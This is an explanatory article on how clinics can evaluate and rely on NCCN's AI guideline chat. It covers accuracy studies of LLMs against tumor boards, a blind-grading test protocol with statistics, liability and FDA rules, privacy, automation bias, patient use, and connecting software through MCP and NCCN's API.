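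Because there were only 30 patients, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's concordance is wide, from about 52% to 83%. GPT-5.4 was fully concordant for all ten patients with stage I disease but for neither of the two with stage IV. It did better on pancreatic and stomach cancer (8 of 10 each) than on colorectal cancer (5 of 10), where treatment after surgery depends on more test results and is more often optional.

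The most common serious error was recommending further treatment where the guideline allowed either treatment or monitoring. NCCN's chat could make the same mistake by turning "consider" into "recommend". GPT-5.4 also gave inconsistent answers. The researchers ran each patient three times under each of the German, European and NCCN guidelines, and all three runs agreed for only 68% of the patient and guideline combinations. Users of NCCN's chat could also get different answers to the same question, so two colleagues who disagree can compare the linked nodes.

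In the Turkish study, Gemini did better than MedGemma, a smaller Google model trained on medical text. The two senior board members judged 2.3% of Gemini's recommendations harmful, compared with 12.3% to 14.7% of MedGemma's. MedGemma often recommended chemotherapy for patients the board had chosen only to monitor. At one setting it did so for 49 of 84 such patients, compared with 8 for Gemini.

The study can't separate the guideline's effect from the difference between the models, because MedGemma never received the guideline text. The judges came from the board whose decisions served as the standard. They didn't know which model had written an answer, but they may have favored their own board's plan.

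Gemini also has a serious weakness that its average doesn't show. The board chose surgery or a similar procedure for nine patients, and Gemini's recommendation matched for only three. For the other six, it recommended palliative chemotherapy, which aims to control the cancer and relieve symptoms, not to cure. These cases barely affect an average over 300 patients, but a wrong choice could make such a patient miss the chance of an operation.

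In the melanoma study, the oncologists rated each answer on a four-point scale of agreement with the board. They gave one of the two lowest ratings to about 6% of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with 19% for Gemini and 21% for DeepSeek. The ratings differed even though all four models had the same guidelines.

Many of these melanoma cases were simple. The board recommended surgery alone for 68% of the patients, so a model could do well by recommending it too. Babic and colleagues also point out that hospitals in poorer countries can't always give immunotherapy or targeted drugs to every eligible patient. If a board works around a shortage, its recommendations will differ from those of a chat that follows NCCN's guidelines, for reasons unrelated to the chat's accuracy.

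Older studies show a similar gap between simple and complex cases. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patients. In breast and prostate cancer, the models' agreement with doctors was as high as 93% or 94%. In complex cases of sarcoma, a group of rare cancers of bone and soft tissue, it was between 20% and 60%. The studies used different models, prompts and definitions of agreement, so the type of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

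One study in the review tested a chatbot built on Anthropic's Claude 2 and NCCN guidelines. It was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for Claude 2 alone and 78% for GPT-4. Adding the guidelines raised Claude 2's accuracy by only three percentage points, though Konzmann and colleagues call the gains from adding guidelines substantial.

### General models and medical AI tools

A medical AI tool isn't necessarily more accurate than a general chatbot. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chat from a widely used medical reference. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

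The general models scored higher than the medical AI tools on all three tests, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations.

| System | HealthBench score |
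|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% |

The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

Both companies criticized the study, according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health research. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws", and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. It also accused the researchers of bias, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*.

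The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one of the journal's referees found fundamental flaws in the design and conclusions of the first version of the paper, but accepted that general models might well score highly on standard tests.

The general models' lead could be exaggerated. The exam questions are public, so these models may have seen them in training. OpenAI's own model came first on HealthBench, which OpenAI created. A panel of three AI models graded answers, and Vollmer and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favor long, confident and heavily structured text. However, these problems don't show that OpenEvidence or UpToDate is better.

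The result is weak evidence of how NCCN's chat would compare, because most exam questions have nothing to do with cancer treatment and a chat restricted to NCCN's guidelines should decline to answer them. To compare the systems fairly, researchers would ask each one what the current guideline recommends and check the answers against the relevant node in the guideline.

### Whether patients do better

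None of these comparisons measured whether patients benefited. Almost all the studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed used past cases to test whether an AI system would have given the same advice. One compared survival between groups of patients, defined by the treatments that the model and the board had selected. Since no doctor had used the model's advice, that comparison can't show how patients would have fared if doctors had used it.

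Unell and colleagues cite studies that link guideline-based treatment to longer survival, which is some indirect evidence that following guidelines helps. But patients fit enough for the full recommended treatment would probably live longer anyway, so the treatment may not explain the whole difference.

Even if following the guideline helps, the benefit of a chat depends on what doctors would have done without it. Suppose a chat gives the right recommendation in 96 of 100 cases and clinics always follow its answers. A clinic that previously followed the guideline in 80 cases would now follow it in 96. A specialist clinic that previously followed it in 98 would make two more errors, unless it checked the answers and caught the mistakes.

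## Deciding whether a clinic should rely on it

A clinic can measure how often the chat reports the guideline correctly and how often its own clinicians do so without it. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist and executive at Tennessee Oncology, starts her evaluations by asking whether a tool works as claimed, according to Gallagher and Blakely's *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (2026). About 100 test questions are enough to give a rough answer.

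Before testing the chat, the clinic should get NCCN's written permission, because NCCN's licence restricts the use of its content in testing AI software. The testers also need expanded access or Plus AI. Each question should start a new conversation so that earlier questions can't influence the answer, and a free account allows only two sessions a month, so 100 questions would take 50 months.

### Choosing the questions and fixing the answers

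Invented questions tend to resemble textbook cases, so it is better to have clinicians write down every guideline question that comes up over a few weeks, in the words they would type, and then pick from the list at random. The clinic can also add harder questions, as in this mix.

| Type of question | Number | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, from the clinic's list | 60 | Adjuvant regimens for the 72-year-old with dMMR colon cancer | The regimens at her node, with their labels and footnotes |
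| Affected by a recent update | 15 | Second-line treatment of lung cancer with an EGFR mutation | The options in the current version, including any new ones |
| Missing a deciding fact | 10 | Adjuvant regimens for stage III colon cancer, with no mismatch repair result | A request for the result, or both branches with their conditions |
| Not answered by the guidelines | 15 | Which of two preferred regimens works better | A statement that the guideline doesn't compare them |

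OncLive reports that version 1.2026 of NCCN's guideline for non-small cell lung cancer added datopotamab deruxtecan as a preferred second-line regimen for tumors with an EGFR mutation. A chat using older data would leave out that regimen.

Questions that leave out a fact test whether the chat treats "unknown" as "no". Puneeth Indurlal of American Oncology Network, a group of cancer practices, warned a conference panel about this error and said software that can't find a biomarker result should flag the gap and ask (Gallagher, 2026, *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*).

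Before anyone asks the chat a question, a clinician who will not be grading writes the answer key. For each question, the key gives the correct node, the acceptable regimens, both category labels, the footnotes that apply, and the guideline's version and date. If the guideline doesn't answer a question, the key records where the clinician looked. Writing the key first matters because a grader who reads a fluent answer can come to believe that a neighboring branch was the right one.

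One person then enters all the questions exactly as written and saves the replies. Krollmann and colleagues recommend standard prompts and reference documents chosen in advance, because otherwise a difference between two runs may come from a change in the wording or the source.

### Grading the answers blind

Two clinicians grade every answer against the key without seeing each other's marks. For a baseline, colleagues can answer the same questions from the Navigator or the PDF without the chat, and the clinic can mix their answers with the chat's. Someone other than the graders should put all the answers in one plain format and remove the links, which a third person can check separately. The graders may still recognize the chat's style, so it is worth asking them to guess each answer's source and reporting how often they were right.

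Suppose each grader passes 85 of the chat's 100 answers, and they agree on 90.

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 80 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 10 |

Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two people who each pass 85% of answers at random would often agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The probability that both graders pass the same answer by chance is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and the probability that both fail it is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so pₑ is their sum, 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

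The correction is larger when nearly all the answers pass. If each grader passed 95 answers and they again agreed on 90, they would never have failed the same answer, and kappa would be about −0.05. The correction is smaller when passes and failures are balanced. *Proof-of-concept study of a small language model chatbot for breast cancer* compared a chatbot built on the German breast cancer guideline with a tumor board on 100 yes-or-no treatment recommendations. Agreement was 86%, lower than in the example above, but kappa was higher, at 0.72, because chance alone would have produced agreement only about half the time.

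A low kappa usually means that the grading rules are vague. The graders should discuss a few disputed answers, tighten the rules and grade again before a third clinician settles the remaining disputes.

### Grading errors by possible harm

Each error needs a grade for the harm it could do if someone acted on it, because an error rate that counts a wrong version number the same as a wrong drug is of little use to a clinic. The examples again concern the 72-year-old.

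| Grade | Possible effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | None on treatment | The right regimens, with an old version number |
| Moderate | Delay, cost or an avoidable dispute | A category 2A regimen labeled 2B, so that the clinic expects the insurer to refuse |
| Serious | Worse treatment or injury | The regimens for pMMR tumors, with no mention of immunotherapy |

The graders should also note whether opening the linked node would have exposed the error. A wrong branch is easier to miss there than a wrong label.

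### What 100 questions can show

If the chat answers 100 questions without an error, its true error rate could still be about 3%. This upper bound is the error rate p at which the chat would answer all n questions without an error only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With 100 questions, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 questions answered without an error.

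When there are some errors, the exact 95% interval has a lower and an upper limit. For five errors in 100, the lower limit is the error rate at which five or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the error rate at which five or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Errors | Questions | True error rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | Up to 18% |
| 0 | 100 | Up to 3.0% |
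| 0 | 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 15 | 300 | 2.8% to 8.1% |

The first row applies to the 15 questions that the guidelines can't answer. Even if the chat correctly declines all 15, it might still invent answers to nearly one in five such questions in regular use.

The overall error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the chat gets 1 of the 60 routine questions wrong (1.7%) and 4 of the 40 harder ones (10%), for an overall rate of 5%. If only a tenth of the clinic's real questions are hard, the error rate in daily use would be about 2.5% (0.9 × 1.7% + 0.1 × 10%).

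The clinic should set its pass mark before it sees any answers. "No serious errors in 100" is a natural but strict choice, since a chat with a true serious error rate of 1% would fail 63% of the time. A chat that passes could still have a rate of 3%, or about six serious errors a month at 200 questions a month, before any clinician check. A pass on a test of this size can therefore support using the chat to find the right node faster, but only if a clinician reads that node every time.

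A larger test takes more staff time. If writing the answer key takes 10 minutes per question and each of two graders needs five, 100 questions take about 33 hours and 300 take 100 hours. Three clinics that treat similar patients could share the work and pool their results.

### Repeating questions and testing again

Because an LLM's answers to the same question vary, the clinic should ask roughly 20 of the questions three times each. If the chat gets a particular question wrong one time in ten, asking once has a 10% chance of revealing the problem and asking three times has a 27% chance. The clinic should leave the repeats out of the main error count, because three answers to one question provide little information about the chat's accuracy on the others.

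The clinic needs to test again when NCCN changes the chat or a panel revises a guideline that the clinic uses heavily. The answer key needs updating first, or the graders will mark correct new answers as errors. A supplier can also replace the underlying model without users noticing, so a short test every month or two is a sensible precaution.

Using the same questions makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the chat got 5 of 100 wrong in the first test and 11 in the second, including the original five. Six answers have gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If the chat had not changed, each switch would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. That is good evidence that the chat has become worse, and the clinic can examine those six answers to see where. Each round should also include a few new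 questions, in case NCCN has fixed the specific errors that the clinic reported.

### Who answers for the decision

NCCN's terms leave responsibility with the clinician. Its *End User License Agreement* (February 2025 version) allows clinicians to use NCCN content to support diagnosis and treatment, but NCCN expects them to apply independent professional judgment to each patient. The agreement describes the content as educational, not medical advice, and disclaims its suitability for any specific patient's care. NCCN provides the content "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate or current, and excludes liability for any damages, including loss of life, as far as the law permits. A disclaimer on JNCCN 360, another NCCN site, also rejects responsibility for how anyone applies the guidelines.

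These terms predate the chat, and NCCN can change them at any time, so whoever approves the chat should read the current version. They also limit each registration to one person, so a shared clinic login would break them. It would also leave the clinic with no record of who asked what.

Disclaimers of this kind are common. A clinic can't plan on recovering its losses from NCCN, even though a court might not enforce every part of the disclaimer. Travis Osterman, who directs cancer clinical informatics at Vanderbilt-Ingram Cancer Center, told an NCCN policy summit that the licence and malpractice risks stay with the treating oncologist, however good such tools become (CancerNetwork, *Advancing AI in Oncology*, 2025). Blakely holds herself responsible for any order in her name and would not let an AI agent place one for her. She told the conference panel that it was unclear whether software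 makers would share the liability.

Vendors are trying to avoid liability. Gallagher reports that Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, another group of cancer practices, told the same panel that his organization's recent contract with Anthropic placed no liability on the vendor. Bilbrey expects risk to move to practices as such terms spread. He also worked on an AI playbook for community practices, which covers what to consider in contracts and what to expect in the next three to five years (Bilbrey, 2026, in *Writing an AI Playbook for Oncology Practices*). A clinic that pays for the chat could ask its malpractice insurer whether the policy covers decisions made with AI.

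If a decision is later disputed, the clinician will need to show how they reached it. Indurlal says a practice should not adopt a tool whose recommendations it can't trace. For this chat, the record should name the guideline page and its version, and give the clinician's reason for the decision. Citing the chat's recommendation alone would be a weak defense, because NCCN's terms require independent judgment.

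### Whether the FDA might treat it as a medical device

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency reads the law. The FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The law firm Covington found that the guidance keeps many of the earlier policies (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

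Software must meet all four criteria to be excluded. The table shows how they might apply to NCCN's chat.

| Criterion | In the chat's favor | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Users type findings that a professional has already reported | A version that interpreted scans or raw genetic sequence files would fail |
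| It displays or analyzes medical information | The law names clinical practice guidelines as an example | The FDA expects the information not to omit anything material |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Lists of treatment options qualify | Patients can use the chat too, and a reply could read as an instruction |
| It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently | Each answer links to a node in the guideline | NCCN has not published the model's name or any test results |

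Several of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device resemble the chat. One uses practice guidelines to list treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. Another uses the result of an authorized EGFR test to identify approved drugs for lung cancer. The kidney example meets the fourth criterion because the software identifies the guideline, shows how the patient's facts match its criteria and reports missing information. A chat reply that gave the 72-year-old's regimens without mentioning that they depend on mismatch repair status would fall short of that example.

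Software that gives only one recommendation still fails the third criterion, but under the 2026 revision the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The 72-year-old has two preferred regimens, so a reply that named just one might not qualify for this exception.

The FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. There is usually time for that review when choosing a cancer drug, but often not when treating a high fever during chemotherapy, so a clinic should not use the chat for such emergencies.

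The hardest point in deciding whether the chat is a medical device is who uses it. The FDA says that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device, and anyone can open a free NCCN account. However, the FDA still applies its existing digital health policies to software for patients, and under some of them it chooses not to enforce the device rules for low-risk functions. NCCN might also argue that the chat provides general reference information, not recommendations about a patient. The classification depends on the intended use of each function, so a clinic should ask NCCN how it classifies the chat for clinicians and for patients. Neither classification would establish how accurate the chat is, and software outside the device category reaches clinics without the FDA having tested it.

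### Patient data in the chat

The September 2025 version of NCCN's *Privacy Policy* does not mention a chat or patient information. It gives NCCN and others involved in running the site the right to transmit, monitor, store and use what users submit, and disclaims liability for that information. These terms are ordinary for a website that handles registrations and orders, but a clinic needs more than these terms before its staff enter medical details about identifiable people.

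The clinic should get written answers to these questions:

- Does the company that supplies the LLM receive the questions, and may it keep them or train on them?
- How long does NCCN store the chat history, who can read it, and can the user delete it?
- Will NCCN sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US privacy law generally requires before an outside company handles identifiable patient data for a clinic?
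- Who will tell the clinic if there is a breach, and how soon?

Until the clinic has the answers, the simplest rule is to type only the facts that affect the guideline's recommendations, leaving out names, record numbers and exact treatment dates. For example, staff can type "six weeks after surgery" instead of the date and hospital. They should not paste in whole clinic notes, which often contain identifying details that are easy to miss. Removing names may not be enough for a very rare cancer, since the diagnosis, age and treatment history together could identify the patient.

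### What ESMO asks of such tools

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), a professional society for cancer doctors, published its first guidance on LLMs in October 2025. A 20-member panel with a range of backgrounds, including oncology, AI, ethics and the patient perspective, agreed on 23 statements. The guidance divides LLM tools into three types by who uses them (ESMO, 2025).

| Type | Examples | What ESMO expects |
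|---|---|---|
| 1. For patients | Chatbots for education and symptom support | Supervised care pathways, clear routes to a clinician, data protection |
| 2. For health professionals | Decision support, documentation, translation | Formal validation, openness about limitations, human accountability for decisions |
| 3. In the background of hospital systems | Data extraction, summaries, trial matching | Testing before use, continuous monitoring, revalidation when processes or data sources change |

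NCCN's chat is a type 2 tool when an oncologist uses it and a type 1 tool when a patient does. NCCN's links and its staff's checks of the data partly meet the requirements for type 2, but without published test results the clinic has to do much of the validation itself. The revalidation requirement formally covers type 3 tools, but it exists because a system can change after approval, and that applies equally to NCCN's chat, whose model and guidelines change.

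ESMO also warns that outputs depend on complete and correct inputs. OpenEvidence's vice president Samyukta Mullangi likewise told the conference panel that the main failure of the company's own tool is "wayfinding", in which a badly framed question retrieves the wrong sources. A clinic that adopts the chat should therefore train its staff to write good questions, and test it with some badly written ones.

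### The case for and against relying on it

Clinicians working outside their usual field probably benefit most. Patients with cancer often have other illnesses and see several doctors. *How AI Could Help Doctors Across the Cancer Care Team* (Markman, 2026) argues that AI could help primary care doctors and other specialists with the cancer treatment questions they receive. Blakely practices in a rural area, where she now sees cancers she once rarely treated. She compares OpenEvidence's answers with what colleagues tell her.

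These clinicians are also the least likely to notice a wrong answer. A colon cancer specialist would see at once that a reply had ignored mismatch repair testing, while a family doctor might not know the test exists. Osterman said AI can help clinicians who know they need help, but not those who don't realize it. The chat can't correct a mistaken assumption that nobody asks about.

The FDA guidance describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to fail to act because the software did not prompt them. In OncLive's *Emphasizing the Importance of Vigilance When Using AI in Oncology* (2026), the oncologist Matthew Kurian advises both trainees and experienced clinicians to check an AI answer before relying on it, especially when the latest results may not be published yet.

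A more accurate chat can make this problem worse if clinicians check its answers less often. Suppose that 2 in 100 answers contain a serious error, and that clinicians who open the linked node catch three-quarters of these errors. If they always open it, they miss a serious error in one answer in 200. Now suppose that an improved chat makes half as many errors, but clinicians trust it more and open the link for only one answer in five. They then catch 15% of the errors, and about one answer in 118 contains a serious error that they miss.

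A clinic can test how well its staff check the chat's answers against the guideline. It could give them 20 saved answers, including four that have been altered, and count how many of the four they find. It could repeat the test with new answers some months later to see whether staff have become less careful.

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is a slower risk. Osterman cited an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors who routinely used AI to find polyps did worse once it was turned off, and worse than doctors who did not use AI. Because the study was observational, other changes could explain part of the decline, and spotting a polyp on a screen is a different skill from following a guideline. Osterman doubted that reliance is always harmful, since decision support can prevent errors. He also suggested that AI could identify gaps in a clinician's knowledge and help fill them.

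Health leaders disagree about how much the risk of clinicians losing skills to AI matters. Eric Poon of Duke Health says clinicians are already uneasy when AI is unavailable, and asks which skills they need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at The MetroHealth System, recalls similar fears that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't be able to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says the technology improved over 15 to 20 years until they often didn't need to (Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

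Chehade's comparison is only partly reassuring for a guideline chat, because those surgeons gained a better way to handle complications. An oncologist who can no longer follow a flowchart has lost the means of checking the chat, and nothing has yet replaced it. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to add safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. In a cancer clinic, doctors could write down a provisional plan before opening the chat, and trainees could find the node by hand before using the chat to check themselves.

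### When patients use it

In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research group, about one in three US adults had used AI for health information in the past year, and one in five of those users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason (Flinn 2026, *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*). Without NCCN's chat, these patients may ask another chatbot or nobody at all. Compared with a general chatbot, NCCN's chat at least starts from current recommendations.

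A clinic that tests the chat only with oncologists' questions will learn little about how well it serves patients. Patients may not know their cancer's stage or their tumor's test results, or may describe them in everyday words. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, Miriam Koopman, a co-author of the ESMO guidance, warns that partial or unclear questions can produce misleading answers and that patients differ widely in how well they understand the technology. A clinic that wants to recommend the chat to patients could rewrite 20 of its test questions as a patient would ask them and see whether the chat asks for the missing facts.

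Individual cases give reasons both for and against relying on chatbots. Flinn describes Joel Granoff, whose doctor suggested watching and waiting after a prostate biopsy found no cancer. Granoff gave his records to ChatGPT, which replied that the biopsy had missed the suspicious area, and he has since been diagnosed with prostate cancer. Blakely recalls a patient who refused an iron preparation because a chatbot had warned of low phosphate levels, a complication Blakely had never seen. Low phosphate is a known side effect of at least one intravenous iron product, so the warning may have been accurate. The patient needed someone to explain how likely it was with that particular product and the risks of leaving the anemia untreated.

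The safest use for a patient is preparing for an appointment. For example, she could ask which test results affect the choice of treatment for stage III colon cancer, and use the answer to plan questions for her oncologist. If she is wondering whether to stop capecitabine, she needs an answer from someone who knows her kidney function, her side effects and what she wants from treatment. A patient with new or worsening symptoms should phone the clinic, and should do so immediately if she has a fever during chemotherapy.

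ESMO expects patients to use these tools within supervised care, but nobody supervises someone using a free NCCN account at home. The clinic can provide some supervision by asking patients what they have read and inviting them to bring the chat's answers to appointments. Mullangi says checking a source in front of a patient has built trust. With NCCN's chat, the oncologist can open the linked node and show the patient which branch applies to her and why a regimen she has read about does or doesn't fit.

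## Connecting other software to the guidelines

An oncologist who uses NCCN's AI chat has to leave the patient's record, open a website and type in facts that the record already contains. Some hospitals will want the recommendations inside their own AI application, which requires a written agreement with NCCN that covers AI and a technical connection that keeps the content current. NCCN's MCP tools are the newest such connection. Its older developer API (application programming interface, a way for one program to request data from another) and its licences for health record vendors cover some of the same content.

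### How a request travels through MCP

Without a common standard, connecting three AI applications to four data sources could take 12 separate pieces of software, one for each pair. If the applications and sources all support MCP, each needs only one.

*Architecture* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, describes three components. The host is the application the clinician uses, such as a hospital's own chat, and it coordinates the LLM. A server is a program that offers data or functions, such as a search of the guidelines. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server, so a host connected to both the guidelines and the hospital's patient records would run two clients.

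The following exchange about the 72-year-old with colon cancer is invented, and NCCN's real tools may work differently.

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list with one entry, `find_recommendation`, and a description of what the tool does and which facts it needs.
2. The oncologist asks which drugs to consider after surgery. The LLM compares the question with the description, selects the tool and fills in the facts.
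3. The client sends the call to the server.
4. The server finds the matching node and returns its contents.
5. The LLM writes a reply from those contents, and the host displays it.

The call in step 3 might look like this, with the technical fields left out:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_recommendation",
            "arguments": {"cancer": "colon", "stage": "III",
                          "T": "T3", "N": "N1",
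                          "mismatch_repair": "deficient",
                          "setting": "after surgery"}}}
```

The server might return this data:

```
{"guideline": "Colon Cancer", "version": "5.2025",
 "regimens": [
   {"name": "FOLFOX + atezolizumab",
    "preference": "preferred", "evidence": "2A"},
   {"name": "CAPOX + atezolizumab",
    "preference": "preferred", "evidence": "2A"}],
 "footnotes": ["Benefit of adding oxaliplatin not proven
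                at age 70 or older"],
 "link": "(address of the node)"}
```

The Model Context Protocol project released the current version of the standard on 28 July 2026. In that version, each request is self-contained, so the server doesn't have to keep track of earlier ones. If the oncologist then asks, "What if it were T4?", the host has to send the other facts again or pass back a reference number that the server issued for the case.

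The same version lets a server request missing facts. If the call left out the mismatch repair result, the server could reply that it needs more input. The host would then ask the oncologist and repeat the call with the answer. That would be more dependable than relying on the LLM to detect the gap, but only if NCCN builds its server to make such requests.

MCP also limits the patient information that the server receives, because the full conversation stays with the host and the server gets only the call. The hospital still has to check what the LLM puts into each call, since the LLM could add a name or date of birth that the tool doesn't need. The company that supplies the LLM may receive the whole conversation, so the hospital's contract with that company matters at least as much for privacy as its contract with NCCN.

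MCP delivers the data but doesn't check the LLM's reply, which could still leave out the footnote about age. A hospital can reduce this risk by displaying the returned regimens, labels and footnotes unchanged beside the reply.

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT for Healthcare suggest how often answers go wrong even when a model has official data. In September 2026, OpenAI connected the product to patient records and nine public data sets, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians rated the accuracy of its answers to complex questions as "good" or better 98.6% of the time for drug labels and 93.2% for Medicare coverage policies. The article names five of the nine data sets, and NCCN's guidelines are not among them, so a product with "trusted medical sources" may not include NCCN's guidelines.

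### What NCCN has announced about its tools

NCCN has said that its MCP tools are for hospitals and software companies. It has not published a list of the tools, a price, detailed rules on who can use them or a release date. A hospital can't plan a budget or a schedule on that basis, but it can ask NCCN for the details it would need:

- Does a tool return the node itself, with its labels and footnotes, or an answer that NCCN's own LLM has written?
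- Which guidelines do the tools cover?
- Does each result include the guideline's version, its date and a link to the node?
- May the hospital store results in the patient's record?
- Which version of MCP does the server support?

The first question matters most because, if the tool returns a finished answer, the hospital's LLM will probably rewrite text that another LLM has already paraphrased. Each rewrite could omit a condition attached to a recommendation.

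The July 2026 release of MCP changed how applications connect, so software written for the earlier version may need changes. The MCP project now promises at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature. A hospital should budget for this maintenance even if NCCN charges nothing for the tools.

### The developer API and vendor licences

NCCN's older API supplies data in XML and JSON, two common formats that software can read. In late 2024, NCCN's *Developer API* listed five products available this way: the compendia for drugs, biomarkers and radiation therapy, the criteria for imaging, and the chemotherapy order templates. The guidelines themselves were available only as PDFs.

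Software using that API could look up whether NCCN lists atezolizumab for colon cancer and in which category, but it couldn't follow the flowchart to find out which branch applies to a patient. If the MCP tools return the flowchart's nodes, developers will be able to write software that does this without reconstructing the flowchart from a PDF.

To use the API, a customer needs an access key from NCCN and must connect from internet addresses registered in advance. NCCN updates the data whenever it updates the underlying product and sends a notice called a Flash Update. The customer's software must be programmed to request the new data, or it will keep showing the old recommendation.

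Many hospitals already receive some NCCN content through a vendor. In 2025, NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* named the health record companies Epic, Oracle and Meditech among its licensees, along with insurers such as Aetna, Cigna and Humana. Customers of a listed vendor don't necessarily get the guidelines. An earlier NCCN list showed Epic, Meditech and Cerner (now part of Oracle) as licensees of the chemotherapy order templates, which set out the drugs and monitoring for a regimen the doctor has already chosen. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor which NCCN products the licence covers, and whether it covers use with AI.

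NCCN also licenses the guidelines to companies that sell AI products, including OpenEvidence. Its agreement with Viz.ai, announced in January 2026, covers breast, prostate and bladder cancer, according to *Viz.ai and NCCN Collaborate to Integrate NCCN Guidelines into Clinical Workflows* (2026). Viz.ai's software takes data from the patient's record, compares it with the guideline and flags missing tests. A hospital without its own developers would probably find it easier to buy a licensed product like this than to build one.

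| Route | NCCN content | How an update arrives | Who checks the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tools | Not yet specified | Probably with the next call, unless the application has stored an old result | NCCN has not said |
| Developer API | Compendia and order templates | The customer's software requests it | The customer |
| Health record vendor | Depends on the licence | NCCN notifies the vendor, which updates its product | The vendor and the hospital |
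| Licensed AI product | Guidelines, sometimes for only a few cancers | The supplier updates its product | NCCN checked OpenEvidence's content; for others, ask the supplier |

For the two older routes, the table lists the customer or the vendor as responsible for the check because NCCN describes sending them data and notices but doesn't mention inspecting their screens. According to its embargo policy, NCCN gives some licensees new content before publication so their products can be ready on time.

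Each extra company in the chain can add delay. Syapse, which licensed the biomarkers compendium in 2018, promised weekly updates (The Cancer Letter's *Syapse to utilize NCCN Biomarkers Compendium for clinical care* (2018)). If a vendor updates its order templates every Monday and a hospital committee reviews the new ones once a month, a change that NCCN publishes on a Tuesday could take more than five weeks to reach a doctor. NCCN also warns in its user agreement that the order templates themselves may lag behind.

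A live MCP connection could deliver the same change on the day of publication, but it would bypass the committee's review. A hospital that relies on that review to catch errors would need to replace it, such as by having a pharmacist read every Flash Update. Live data can also be out of date, because MCP lets a server specify how long an application may reuse certain stored content. If NCCN set that period to 24 hours for guideline pages, a clinician could see a version up to a day old.

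Companies that cite NCCN's guidelines in brochures or slides must submit the final text to NCCN, which gives its first comments within 10 business days. They must submit it again when the guideline's version number changes, even if the recommendation stays the same. This usual review process would not work for a chat, because NCCN could review only a sample of the answers. The contract should therefore state who tests the application, how often, and who can switch it off if the answers are wrong.

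Some of NCCN's rules for brochures would still be useful as tests for an LLM, which could easily break two of them in one sentence. NCCN asks companies to include footnotes with important clinical information, such as which patients a recommendation applies to. It also doesn't let them call its recommendations the "standard of care" and prefers "treatment options".

### What the licence forbids

The February 2025 version of the user agreement lets each registered user view the content for their own non-commercial education or information. Users may not copy, scrape, process or modify it without a separate written agreement. NCCN also prohibits using the content "as an input to" AI software, or to develop, test or train such software.

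It is unclear whether NCCN changed this clause when it launched the chat. A JNCCN 360 notice still online in September 2026 referred readers to the same agreement and required written authorization for any copying. Read literally, the 2025 wording would prohibit a user from pasting a footnote into NCCN's own chat to ask what it means, so one would expect that NCCN revised the clause or added separate terms. Anyone planning a project should save a dated copy of the current text and ask NCCN to confirm in writing what the text permits.

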